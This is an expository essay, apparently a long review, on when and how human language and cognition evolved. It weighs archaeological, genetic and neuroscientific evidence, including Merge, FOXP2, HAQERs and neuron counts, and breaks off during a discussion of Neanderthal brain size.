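Many archaeologists therefore use other symbols as indirect evidence of language. If people wore certain beads to show which group they belonged to, they must have shared a convention about what the beads meant, and words also depend on shared conventions. But a pattern need not mean anything. Weber notes that archaeologists still disagree about whether the engraved eggshells from Diepkloof in South Africa carried a message or were only decoration.

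Estimates of the age of language vary widely, partly because they concern different things. Berwick and Chomsky date Merge to between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago. Hoffecker suggests that the ability to combine a limited set of words in unlimited ways is about 150,000 years old. According to a summary in Scientific American, the psychologist Merlin Donald thought that people began inventing words about 300,000 years ago, after communicating for far longer by mime and simple sounds. Weber cites a proposal that a simple protolanguage, with words but little grammar, preceded the first Acheulean tools, which would make the protolanguage at least 1.7 million years old.

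Brain scans give that last proposal some support. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* describes studies in which making Acheulean tools activated brain regions linked to language. Toolmaking and language both involve putting actions in the right order, so one may have prepared the brain for the other. However, the volunteers were modern people who could already speak, and the overlap may only mean that both tasks use a general ability to plan sequences.

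*Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (Miyagawa and colleagues, 2025) dates the capacity for language using evidence from living populations rather than artefacts. All living human populations have language, and their languages are built in broadly similar ways. If the capacity had evolved after the first populations separated, some people today should lack it or have something quite different. Nobody does, so the capacity must be at least as old as the first separation, which was between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else.

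To estimate when that separation happened, they collected 15 genetic studies published between 2007 and 2023. Nine used whole genomes, three used DNA inherited only from mothers, and three used the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. The median estimate was 136,000 years ago for the whole genomes, 138,000 for the Y chromosome and 110,000 for the maternal DNA. They settled on 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. The individual studies vary far more widely, with lower limits as recent as 53,000 years ago and upper limits as old as 210,000.

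If the inference holds, Merge is older than any date in Berwick and Chomsky's range. But the inference assumes that the populations stayed apart after they split. *Middle Stone Age symbolic material culture and its significance* cites evidence that different human groups in Africa exchanged genes between 300,000 and 12,000 years ago. A useful mutation that arose in one group after the split could therefore have spread to the others and been inherited by everyone alive today.

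The argument also dates the capacity for language, which may be much older than its use. Every human population can learn to read, so by the same reasoning the capacity for reading existed 135,000 years ago, about 130,000 years before writing was invented.

Miyagawa and colleagues also suggest that language triggered modern behaviour, because pigments, beads and engravings became routine about 100,000 years ago, some 35,000 years after their date for the capacity for language. The evidence is too weak to support this. Their date is the latest by which the capacity existed, so the real delay could be several times longer, and the genetic data don't show when people started talking. They accept that their method cannot determine whether language evolved gradually or all at once.

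### What Neanderthals made

The Neanderthal line split from ours, probably more than 500,000 years ago. If language arose only in *Homo sapiens* and symbols are a sign of language, Neanderthals should not have left any symbols.

There is a fair amount of evidence of symbolic behaviour among Neanderthals. At Krapina in Croatia, archaeologists found eagle talons about 130,000 years old with cut marks and polish, which suggest that Neanderthals wore them as jewellery. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* reports that João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico point to pigments, pierced beads and burials at other sites. Weber describes ring-shaped structures that early Neanderthals built inside Bruniquel Cave in France 176,000 years ago, and a deer bone from Germany that a Neanderthal engraved 51,000 years ago. Some researchers also credit Neanderthals with red paintings in Spanish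 caves from about 64,000 years ago, but others dispute this.

A more recent discovery is a pebble from a rock shelter in Segovia, Spain, with a 43,000-year-old Neanderthal fingerprint in red ochre. Halk TV's *Sıradan bir taş sandılar, içinden 43 bin yıllık tarih çıktı* reports the researchers' theory that hollows in the stone looked like eyes and a mouth, and that a Neanderthal added the red fingerprint as a nose. The evidence for the fingerprint is much stronger than the evidence for the face. Modern humans may have been in Europe from about 54,000 years ago, so contact with them could explain the pebble and the engraved bone, but not the talons and the cave structures, which are far too old.

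This is a problem for the view that only *Homo sapiens* developed language. If ornaments are evidence of language, Neanderthals probably had language, and its origin may go back to an ancestor they shared with us. If people can make ornaments without language, the African beads and engravings don't show that *Homo sapiens* had it either. One could argue that only our species had full grammar, but no known ornament shows whether its maker used grammar.

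Miyagawa and colleagues reply that such behaviour was sporadic among Neanderthals and became normal only in *Homo sapiens* after about 100,000 years ago. This is a reasonable reply, because nothing known from Neanderthals compares with the figurines, musical instruments and ornaments that modern humans brought to Europe. But the difference is in quantity, and Scerri and Will describe the African record of *Homo sapiens* as patchy too.

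### More people, or better preservation?

How much people invent can depend on how many of them are in contact, even if their brains stay the same. A technique is lost if nobody learns it properly before the last expert dies. If each apprentice has a one in ten chance of mastering a difficult technique, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of 10 apprentices will master it. With 50 apprentices, that chance falls to about half of one per cent. A small, isolated group therefore keeps losing its difficult techniques, while a larger network retains most of them and has more to build on.

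*The origins of human cumulative culture* stresses that contact also lets groups combine the different things they invented while living apart. A modest rise in population or travel could therefore produce a sharp rise in artefacts. Scerri and Will think Africa's scattered populations took many thousands of years to become large and connected enough for improvements to build on one another reliably.

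If a mutation had made human brains cleverer, the improvement should have lasted, and so should most of the inventions it led to. If population was the cause, inventions should disappear when groups shrink or lose touch with each other, and come back later. The African record looks more like the second pattern, with innovations starting and stopping at different times in different regions.

Uneven preservation can also make gradual development look sudden. Archaeologists know early technology mainly from stone because most wood, hide and bone has rotted. *Strămoșii omului stăpâneau tehnici complexe cu mult înainte de estimările actuale* (Moise, 2026) describes a piece of elephant bone that excavators found at Boxgrove, England, in the 1990s and took for an ordinary fossil. 3D scanning and electron microscopy later revealed dents and embedded flint that identify it as a hammer for sharpening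 handaxes, about 500,000 years old. Near Barcelona, Neanderthals threw wooden objects into mineral-rich water, which coated the wood in limestone before it decayed. According to The Business Times' *Neanderthals used wood for tools, housing*, the hollow moulds are evidence of a carpentry tradition that would otherwise have been lost.

Mithen has argued that decay cannot fully explain the lack of early art. In a passage that Stibbard-Hawkes quotes, he finds it unlikely that people made tattoos and sand paintings for a very long time without also making something in bone or stone. This argument is reasonable when such objects are missing from a whole continent for a long period. It is much weaker for a single region or a gap of a few thousand years, because a group that decorated only skin and wood would leave almost nothing to find.

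### Fast by one clock and slow by another

Even the 600,000 years since stone tools became complicated is a short time by the standards of evolution, at most a tenth of the time since the split from chimpanzees. But at 25 years per generation, 600,000 years is 24,000 generations, and even 50,000 years is 2,000.

Weber notes that computing and genetics advanced through many small steps over the past century, but an archaeologist digging up the remains 40,000 years from now would probably see one giant leap. Our view of the human past is blurred in the same way. When he fitted a series of straight lines to the fossil brain sizes, he found a second acceleration about 113,000 years ago, with a standard error of 64,000 years. With an error that large, we can't tell whether the change took a few centuries or tens of thousands of years.

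Although 100,000 years is short for evolution, it is probably long enough for many genetic changes to spread through large populations. Many people, for example, can digest milk as adults because of gene variants that probably became common within the last 12,500 years or so, after their ancestors began keeping animals.

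## Could one mutation have produced language?

The mutations that let adults digest milk only keep one gene switched on after childhood. In the genetic version of the language hypothesis, a single mutation gave people a new way of thinking, and everyone alive has inherited it. Supporters find this believable because they think the mutation had to supply only one operation, which they call Merge.

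### Building a phrase with Merge

Merge takes two items, α and β, and forms the set {α, β}. Given "the" and "book", it forms {the, book}. That set is also an item, so Merge can join it to "bought" and form {bought, {the, book}}. A few more rounds produce a whole sentence, which can go inside a longer one. Merge can be repeated without limit, so there is no longest sentence.

The sets that Merge builds have no order, so {the, book} is the same set as {book, the}. They record which words belong together but not which comes first. In Chomsky's theory, word order matters only when a speaker has to say the words one at a time.

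Merge can also reuse part of a phrase it has already built. From {bought, {what}} it can form {what, {bought, {what}}}. English speakers pronounce only the first "what", as in "I know what she bought". Linguists call this reuse internal Merge, and joining two separate items external Merge.

Chomsky's followers used to describe grammar with several kinds of specialised rules. *Human language evolution* explains that such complex knowledge could not have evolved in the 100,000 to 200,000 years they allow for language. Once Merge replaced all the rules, only one new thing had to evolve.

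Some linguists find this too convenient. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* objects that advocates include several properties in Merge: it joins exactly two items, can apply to its own results, and can move items. If these properties are separable, each could have evolved on its own.

### Can there be half of Merge?

Berwick and Chomsky argue that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". An ancestor who could build phrases of up to five words was no closer to building phrases of unlimited length than one who could only manage four. So an ancestor either had Merge or lacked it, and they infer that Merge arose in one step. *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (Martins and Boeckx, 2019) quotes this passage and a similar one by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote that there is "no such thing as half-recursion".

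Martins and Boeckx reply that the argument confuses what the brain does with how it does it. An operation that can be written in one line may need a lot of machinery in the brain, which many genes may help to build. They point out that half-counting and half-walking on two legs are also hard to imagine, but nobody concludes that a single mutation produced counting or walking on two legs. They know of no case in which one mutation created a new behaviour.

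Martins and Boeckx also suggest a possible intermediate stage, in which language had external Merge and nested links between words. Internal Merge and crossed links would have followed thousands of years later. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the links are nested because the link between "dog" and "chased" sits inside the link between "cat" and "escaped". Swiss German allows links to cross, with a word order like "we Hans the house helped paint", where "Hans" goes with "helped" and "the house" with "paint". Crossed links take more memory to keep track of.

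Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, answer that this complicates the story for no reason. External Merge is Merge restricted to two separate items, and internal Merge is Merge restricted to cases where one item is part of the other. If these two evolved first, evolution would have had to produce two restricted operations before the simpler, unrestricted one. The division of labour between them is also wrong, because internal Merge helps build nested links in sentences as ordinary as "where are you going".

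This is a good answer to the particular stages that Martins and Boeckx proposed. But Berwick and Chomsky also agree that a simple operation need not have a simple evolutionary history, and that many steps came before Merge. Those concessions considerably weaken the case for a single mutation. Even if nobody could have half of Merge, the brain might have needed a long series of changes before one more mutation made Merge possible. Later mutations could have mattered too, since someone with Merge but little working memory would still have spoken in short phrases.

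The argument about AI depends heavily on whether the mutation would have worked in any ape's brain or only in one that millions of years of evolution had already prepared. The total biological change was small only in the first case.

### Klein's mutation and how fast it could spread

Richard Klein attributed the supposed revolution of 50,000 years ago to a mutation that he thought had reorganised the brain and probably given people fully modern language. A change in wiring would not have altered the size of the brain, so skulls would show no trace of it. This makes his proposal very hard to test with fossils.

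Population genetics at least shows how such a mutation would behave. Suppose that people who carry it leave 1 + s times as many children as everyone else, so that s = 0.01 means 1 per cent more. At first there is a single copy, and it can easily disappear. Its carrier may die young, or may happen to pass on the other version of the gene to every child. If the number of copies in the next generation follows a Poisson distribution (the standard formula for counts of chance events) with a mean of 1 + s, then the chance u that the mutation survives satisfies

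1 − u = e^(−(1 + s)u).

When s is small, the solution is close to u = 2s. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone. On average, it would have to arise about 50 times before it did.

The time a beneficial mutation takes to spread depends on its selective advantage, s, and on the size of the population. N people carry 2N copies of each gene, and the ratio of new copies to old ones grows by a factor of about 1 + s in each generation. For the mutation to go from one copy to nearly all of them, that ratio has to rise from about 1/(2N) to about 2N, which takes roughly 2 ln(2N)/s generations. For N = 10,000 and s = 0.01, that is about 2,000 generations, or some 50,000 years.

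A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage that appeared 50,000 years ago would therefore only now be reaching the last few people. The actual spread would have been even slower, because the formula treats humanity as one population that mixes freely, while people were spread over more than one continent. With a 10 per cent advantage, the mutation would need only about 5,000 years to spread, which an archaeologist might well take for a sudden change. So Klein's proposal requires a mutation with a large advantage. Berwick and Chomsky's proposal allows a little more time, but a large advantage would help it too, because they think the mutation happened only once, and a unique mutation with a small advantage would almost certainly have died out.

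### One large step or several smaller ones?

In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and calculated what follows from them. They assumed a window of about 100,000 years and an effective population of at most 10,000 to 15,000. (Effective population is the size of a freely mixing population in which chance would have the same influence as in the real one. It is usually much smaller than the headcount.) They also assumed that one copy of the mutation gave its carrier the full benefit, and that this benefit didn't depend on how many other people had Merge, since Berwick and Chomsky think Merge first served private thought. If it had first served conversation, the first person to have it would have had nobody to use it with.

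They found that spreading is not the problem. In their model, a mutation that doubles the number of offspring has about an even chance of reaching everyone, while one with an advantage of 1/30 has a chance of about 3 per cent. (The 2s formula would give nearly 7 per cent, because their model assumes that chance plays a larger role.)

Large beneficial mutations are very rare. According to a result from the geneticist H. Allen Orr, the sizes of new beneficial mutations should follow an exponential distribution, with many small ones and very few large ones. De Boer and colleagues set the average advantage at 1/30, which makes large mutations more likely than their data suggested. Even so, the chance that a beneficial mutation at least doubles the number of offspring is e^(−30), or less than one in ten trillion. Such a mutation would be more likely to spread than a small one, but not by nearly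 enough to make up for its rarity.

They then simulated populations that accumulated mutations until the total advantage reached 1, meaning twice as many offspring. The populations practically never got there in one step. By their formula, the average successful mutation gives an advantage of between 6 and 7 per cent, so reaching 1 would take roughly 15 mutations. Most runs also included at least one fairly large step, with an advantage of between 10 and 40 per cent.

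The average of 1/30 comes from a small set of measurements on viruses, because nobody has comparable data for humans, and de Boer and colleagues acknowledge that it is very uncertain. The comparison also assumes that Merge had an enormous effect on the number of children people raised, but an operation that eventually led to mathematics could have been only moderately useful to a hunter-gatherer. Under the same distribution, about 5 per cent of beneficial mutations bring an advantage of at least 10 per cent, so a single mutation with an advantage of that size is not especially unlikely.

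The model undermines the claim that there was only enough time for a single mutation, because several mutations can spread through a population at once. It does not rule out a single mutation for language in general.

### FOXP2

For a while, geneticists seemed to have found the gene responsible for language. About half the members of a British family known as KE have severe difficulty articulating words, and problems with grammar. In 2001 researchers traced the disorder to a mutation in FOXP2, a gene that helps control the activity of many other genes. The human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee version by two amino acids.

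In 2002 another team reported that the gene had been through a selective sweep within the last 200,000 years. In a sweep, a useful mutation spreads quickly and carries the surrounding DNA with it, which leaves that stretch with unusually little variation apart from rare, recent changes. The date fitted the idea that a mutation had given *Homo sapiens* speech. But in 2007 geneticists found the same two changes in Neanderthals, which is hard to reconcile with a recent sweep in our species alone.

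In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018) found that mixing populations with different histories had produced a pattern that looked like selection. The 2002 claim was based on a small part of the gene in 20 people, most of them of Eurasian descent. Atkinson and colleagues had whole genomes from 53 people around the world and a second, larger set to check against. When they pooled everyone in the smaller set, in about the same proportions as the original sample, the signal of a sweep reappeared. When they analysed Africans separately from people whose ancestors had left Africa, it disappeared in both groups. Their test for older selection was inconclusive.

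The KE family shows that damage to FOXP2 can disrupt speech and grammar, but language can require a gene without having originated from a mutation in it. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* reports no link between 13 common variants of the gene and language ability in 812 people. The two changes in the human version of the gene are also less special than they once seemed. *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I* found one of them in most ray-finned fishes, though in no other mammal and no bird.

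### NOVA1

A more recent candidate, the gene NOVA1, does at least differ between modern humans and Neanderthals. It makes a protein that affects how brain cells edit the RNA copies of other genes, and one amino acid in that protein has changed in modern humans. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, found the new version in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. The samples are anonymous, so researchers can't check how the people behind those six sequences speak.

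Tajima and colleagues engineered mice to carry the human version. The animals grew normally and called about as often as other mice. Pups taken from their mothers made a smaller proportion of calls with jumps in pitch, and more of those calls were high. When adult males courted females, their highest calls varied more in pitch. The human version also changed how the brain edited four of the 22 genes in a standard list linked to vocal behaviour. But mother mice showed no preference when the researchers played them recordings of both kinds of pup.

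These changes are in the sound of a mouse's calls, so we can learn little about grammar from them. The evidence that natural selection favoured the mutation is also modest. Tajima and colleagues estimate an advantage of s = 0.00082, which would give a new mutation a 0.16 per cent chance of spreading, and it would take hundreds of thousands of years to do so. They think the mutation was already common before the earliest split among living human populations, about 200,000 years ago by their estimate, which would make it much too old to be the one Klein proposed.

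### Regions that control other genes

Most of the DNA that differs between people and chimpanzees does not code for proteins, and some of it controls when and where genes are active. Human ancestor quickly evolved regions, or HAQERs, are mostly non-coding and make up less than 0.1 per cent of the genome. They changed unusually fast after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees but before the later split from the ancestors of Neanderthals.

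In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (2026), Casten, Koomar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 350 American children who had taken 17 language and cognitive tests between kindergarten and fourth grade. They calculated each child's polygenic score for general cognitive performance, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on that trait. They then separately calculated the part of the score that came from HAQERs.

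About 300,000 variants in the rest of the genome explained 3.7 per cent of the differences in how well children repeated sentences. Adding 1,763 variants in HAQERs brought this to 7.7 per cent. The HAQER score had no clear connection with non-verbal intelligence. In a separate sample, people with a larger number of rare variants that restored the ancestral form in or near HAQERs were more likely to have a language disorder, but they did not start walking later.

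The effects were much weaker in the larger samples used to check the result, which is common when a first study is small. Casten and colleagues attribute this to the briefer language tests in those samples. They also calculated HAQER scores for eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans, another extinct human group, and found that these were higher on average than those of modern people. They urge caution, because polygenic scores are often unreliable when researchers apply them to a different population, and these populations are very different. Still, the fast changes in HAQERs came before the Neanderthal split, so if they helped to make language possible, at least part of the capacity for language is more than 500,000 years old.

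However, a study of this kind could never find the mutation that Berwick and Chomsky propose. It can only detect variants that some people have and others lack, and everyone should have the mutation that produced Merge. The children in the study all had a language and differed only in how good they were at it. HAQERs are evidence that many genetic changes influence language ability, but there could also have been one further change that every living person shares.

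### Reich's search for a genetic switch

If a mutation spread from one person to all of humanity within the last 100,000 years, everyone alive inherited the piece of DNA containing it from that person. Geneticists can estimate how long ago people's copies of each piece of DNA had a common ancestor, so such a recent mutation should stand out.

The geneticist David Reich describes such a search in *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018). His laboratory compared genomes from many populations. They found no place in the genome, apart from the Y chromosome and the DNA inherited only from mothers, where all living people share an ancestor more recent than about 320,000 years ago. This counts against both Klein's date and Berwick and Chomsky's.

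Reich allows that a key mutation could be in a part of the genome that is hard to read, but he thinks few such places remain. He finds it more likely that new ways of living put new demands on people, and that natural selection then made many existing variants slightly more or less common. Selection can change height in this way, without any single gene for tallness. On this account, genetic change would have followed changes in behaviour at least as much as it caused them.

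### Grammar from repeated learning

All these searches assume that genes had to supply the structure of language. The linguist Simon Kirby has spent much of his career studying whether structure instead develops as people learn a language from one another. He calls this process iterated learning.

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, asked volunteers to learn an "alien" language. It had names for 27 moving pictures, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours making one of three movements. At the start, the names were random strings of syllables. Each volunteer studied about half the pictures and then named all 27, including those they had not seen. Their answers became the language the next volunteer studied, and so on through a chain of ten people. None of them knew their answers would be passed on.

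The languages became easier to learn, at first by becoming vague. A single word might come to cover everything that moved sideways, whatever its shape or colour. In a second experiment, whenever several pictures had the same name, the researchers removed all but one of them before passing the language on. This time the names developed meaningful parts. In one chain, names for black objects began with "n", blue ones with "l" and red ones with "r". The ending "-ki" meant that the object moved sideways, and "-plo" meant that it bounced.

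Nobody set out to invent this system. A random name survives only if somebody sees and remembers it, but a learner who has picked up a pattern can work out names they have never seen. Learners therefore pass on patterns more reliably than exceptions. For the same reason, a language that passes through many learners should become more regular, with no change in anyone's genes.

The volunteers already spoke a language and may have carried its habits over. Kirby had earlier got similar structure from computer simulations of simple learners that started with no language, which partly answers this objection. But the alien names only combined three features in a fixed order. None of them contained one phrase inside another, and Merge is supposed to explain the ability to nest phrases in this way.

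Repeated learning can also produce structure in animals that have no language. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (2014), Claidière and colleagues had each baboon copy a pattern of squares that the previous baboon had produced on a touchscreen. The patterns became more regular and easier to copy as they passed from one baboon to the next. Yet baboons in the wild have not developed a language, so human brains must contribute something more, such as a readiness to copy long sequences of sounds or to work out what another person means.

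De Boer and colleagues favour the view that genes and culture evolved together. Once a group has even a crude language, people who learn it more easily have an advantage, so any mutation that helps them learn it can spread. Better learners can then sustain a richer language, which makes the next such mutation more useful.

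## Is a larger brain enough to explain the difference?

People may think better than other apes simply because they have bigger brains. A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and a chimpanzee's about 400 grams. But elephants and whales have much bigger brains than people do, so biologists long used a measure that accounts for body size. This measure, the encephalisation quotient, is an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score between 7 and 8, the highest of any mammal. However, Herculano-Houzel (2009) points out in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. She proposed counting neurons instead.

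### Counting neurons in brain soup

Researchers used to estimate the number of neurons in a brain by counting them in thin slices, which was slow and often unreliable. SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* describes a faster method that Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed in Rio de Janeiro. She hardens the brain with formaldehyde, then mashes it in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei gives the number of cells. A dye that sticks to DNA makes the nuclei visible under a microscope, and a second dye marks those from neurons. She counts the nuclei in a drop of the liquid and scales the result up to the whole volume.

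| Brain | Mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee (predicted) | 0.4 kg | about 27 billion | about 6 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The chimpanzee figures are predictions, not counts. They come from applying Herculano-Houzel's rule for primates to a brain of 400 grams that is 73 per cent cortex, the measurements given in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013).

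The elephant figures come from a single adult male. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that 97.5 per cent of its neurons were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where they may help to control the trunk. The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons. The researchers conclude that human intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. This is reasonable, but Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the cortex and cerebellum mattered together, and the elephant has three times as many neurons in the two combined as we do.

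According to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, researchers who counted neurons in brain slices estimated that the pilot whale's cortex has over 37 billion, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel's group predicted only about 3 billion from their counts in related animals. If the higher figure is right, having many cortical neurons is not enough for human intelligence.

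The widely cited human figure is also uncertain. It is based on four men's brains, and Goriely (2024) calculates in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that, with this sample, the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons. A second group used the same method on five women's brains and got an average of 67 billion. The three studies compared in *The uniqueness of the human brain* also disagree about the cortex alone, with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion.

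### A scaled-up primate brain

Herculano-Houzel found that brains of different kinds of mammal grow by different rules. If M is the mass of a brain and N is its number of neurons, then across species

M ∝ N^1.55 for rodents, and M ∝ N^1.06 for primates.

Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, while neurons stay about the same size across primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent's brain about 35 times heavier, but a primate's only about 11 times heavier. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms. This is why a capuchin monkey can have more than twice as many neurons as a capybara, a giant rodent with a larger brain.

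The rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms. The human brain, the largest of any primate, has 86 billion, only 7 per cent fewer, so Herculano-Houzel calls it a scaled-up primate brain.

The match is weaker for the cortex, where the rule predicts 25 billion neurons and she counted 16 billion. She describes this as slightly below expectations, but it is more than a third lower. Robert Barton, an anthropologist, told SAPIENS that he accepted that primate neurons are densely packed but wanted more data on the trend line, since she had studied only about a dozen of several hundred primate species.

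Other researchers think the arrangement of the brain mattered at least as much as its size. For decades the favourite candidate was the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that people use for planning and self-control. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports that the prefrontal cortex contains only about 8 per cent of human cortical neurons, close to the share in comparable areas of the mouse cortex. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues compared primates directly and found that the region was not relatively larger in humans, according to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016).

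Granger (2020) notes in *Toward the quantification of cognition* that some regions take up a larger share of a human brain than of an ape's, but that their share changes predictably with brain size. A region that looks specially enlarged in humans may therefore be the size it would be in any primate with a brain that big. Granger thinks researchers looking for a special human organ, comparable to a bat's radar, have so far found surprisingly little.

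The case for connections is stronger. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues compared the arcuate fasciculus in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. This bundle of fibres links frontal and temporal areas involved in language, and they found that it reached much further into the temporal lobe in humans. Counting neurons by liquefying a brain can't settle this part of the dispute, because it destroys the wiring.

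However, size and wiring may not be fully separate causes. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas estimates that the cortex has about 100 specialised areas in a galago (a small primate), 270 in a macaque and 360 in a human, but roughly 40 in every rodent from mouse to capybara. He thinks larger primate brains keep most connections local, which lets groups of neighbouring neurons take on separate tasks. If so, a larger primate brain will also be organised differently.

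### The capacity account

*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that more neurons increase the amount of information a brain can store and pass between its systems in a given time. On this account, that general increase explains language, reasoning about relations, complex tools and the understanding of other minds. Others have proposed each of these as the one trait that makes humans special. Cantlon and Piantadosi say each of these "silver bullet" proposals fits its own subject, but an adaptation for grammar would not explain tools, and one for detecting cheating would not explain geometry.

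If they are right, humans should also do better at simple tasks that have nothing to do with any special trait. In one task, the subject sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Monkeys needed about 3,500 trials to get 90 per cent right, chimpanzees about 2,200, and children aged three to five about 200. People can also learn more than 2,500 new pictures in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. Monkeys forget which items were in a list about three times as fast as people do, and pigeons three times as fast as monkeys.

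The gap between chimpanzees and people varies by task. Chimpanzees with a year of practice were about as accurate as people at touching the places where five numerals had briefly flashed on a screen. With six numerals, the chimpanzees got 65 per cent right and the human volunteers got 80 per cent.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also find signs of limited capacity in humans. People struggle with the grammatical sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" because they have to keep too many unfinished clauses in mind. Among children aged three to five, the ability to handle several relations at once accounted for 80 per cent of the age-related differences in understanding that another person can have a false belief.

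One weakness of these comparisons is that the humans already had language. A four-year-old can tell herself "the different one", and adults have taught her for years. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the children's speed. They also cite a test in which volunteers repeated a series of taps on scattered locations, which is hard to put into words. Baboons were reliably above chance only on series of up to four taps, and people on series of up to six. The human lead on this test was much smaller than the tenfold difference in learning the odd-one-out rule.

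A general advantage should also have put toddlers ahead of chimpanzees on physical problems, not only on social ones. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that learning from other people takes more capacity than learning alone, because the learner has to keep up with someone else's pace. This is possible, but they also say capacity is hard to measure directly. Without an independent measure, one can explain almost any result by saying the tasks humans do better at must need more capacity.

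### How a short memory can hide a rule

The most original part of their argument is about why an animal might fail to learn a rule even if its brain could represent it.

Suppose a learner hears A, B, A, B. The four sounds suggest the rule "repeat AB". A learner that can remember only three sounds has "ABA", which fits that rule but also fits "the same forwards and backwards" and many others. It has little reason to prefer any one rule and does best to memorise the sounds, so to an observer it looks like an animal that has no concept of repetition.

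Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a computer model that looks for a short program to describe a sequence. Given "abbabbabb", it can pair "b" with "b", put "a" in front and repeat the result three times. A program is useful only if it is shorter than the sequence. The researchers compared every possible sequence with the shortest program that would produce it, and found that for short sequences the program was generally no shorter. Detecting patterns became useful only when the model could remember more than about four or five items. With less memory, even a perfect reasoner would mostly memorise sequences.

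The exact number depends on which operations the model starts with, so it isn't a measurement of any brain. Still, the result changes how we should interpret failures by apes. When the bonobo Kanzi failed on requests for two objects joined by "and", he may have forgotten part of the request before he could group its words, rather than lacking a rule for building phrases.

They also appeal to a theorem about computers. Some patterns, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's, require a machine to keep a count that grows with the input. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, which need a fixed amount of memory however long the input is. A little more memory can therefore make a new class of problem solvable. But the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas brains have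 a fixed size and deal with short sentences. The theorem shows that such a jump is possible in principle, but it gives no reason to expect one between a chimpanzee's brain and ours.

### Memory for order

In *The Human Evolutionary Transition* (2023), Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind argue more narrowly that the ability to remember the order of events accurately set humans apart. They think other animals keep a fading trace of each thing they perceive. After a light and then a tone, the animal has a weak trace of the light and a strong one of the tone, and it can use the difference to guess which came first. But something brief or faint can also leave a weak trace, so longer sequences soon become confusing.

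The same three researchers had earlier collected 108 experiments on 14 species. Rats needed thousands of trials to do better than chance at telling apart two sequences of three items, whereas people were almost perfect after ten trials. Later, Lind and colleagues tried to train bonobos to tell a yellow square followed by a blue one from a blue square followed by a yellow one. The bonobos still had great difficulty after thousands of trials.

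Memory for order would matter a great deal for language, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. It would also help people copy a recipe or plan several steps ahead. Cantlon and Piantadosi use the same experiments but treat memory for order as one of many abilities that a larger capacity improves. Comparing species on tasks that differ only in whether order matters would help separate the two proposals. If apes nearly match people at remembering single items and fall behind only on their order, that would favour the narrower proposal. Monkeys' memories for items in a list fade faster than people's, which favours the broader one.

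Kanzi is hard to reconcile with a strict version of either view. He could distinguish a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water, so an ape can use word order to understand at least some short sentences. His years of practice with meaningful speech may have helped him more than coloured squares helped the other bonobos.

### Small brains, large brains and long delays

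In 2003 archaeologists on the Indonesian island of Flores found *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall with a brain of roughly 420 cubic centimetres, hardly larger than a chimpanzee's. Stone flakes lay in the same deposits. An ape-sized brain was apparently enough to make stone flakes deliberately, which no wild chimpanzee is known to do, although chimpanzees make simpler tools. Dean Falk and colleagues made a cast of the inside of the skull and reported enlarged frontal and temporal areas, which would suggest that the brain's organisation mattered more than its size. But the flakes are simple, and nothing found with them requires language. The species may also have descended from larger-brained ancestors and kept some of their skills as its brain shrank.

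Neanderthals are the opposite case, with brains as large as ours or slightly larger. Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023), in *The ten-million-year explosion*, describe a 1999 attempt by Michael Beran and colleagues to estimate the flexibility of extinct species from their skulls. They had tested 12 groups of living primates on how well an animal copes when the choice that used to bring a reward stops doing so. Their formula was

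score = 0.05 × (brain volume in cubic centimetres) − 7.2.

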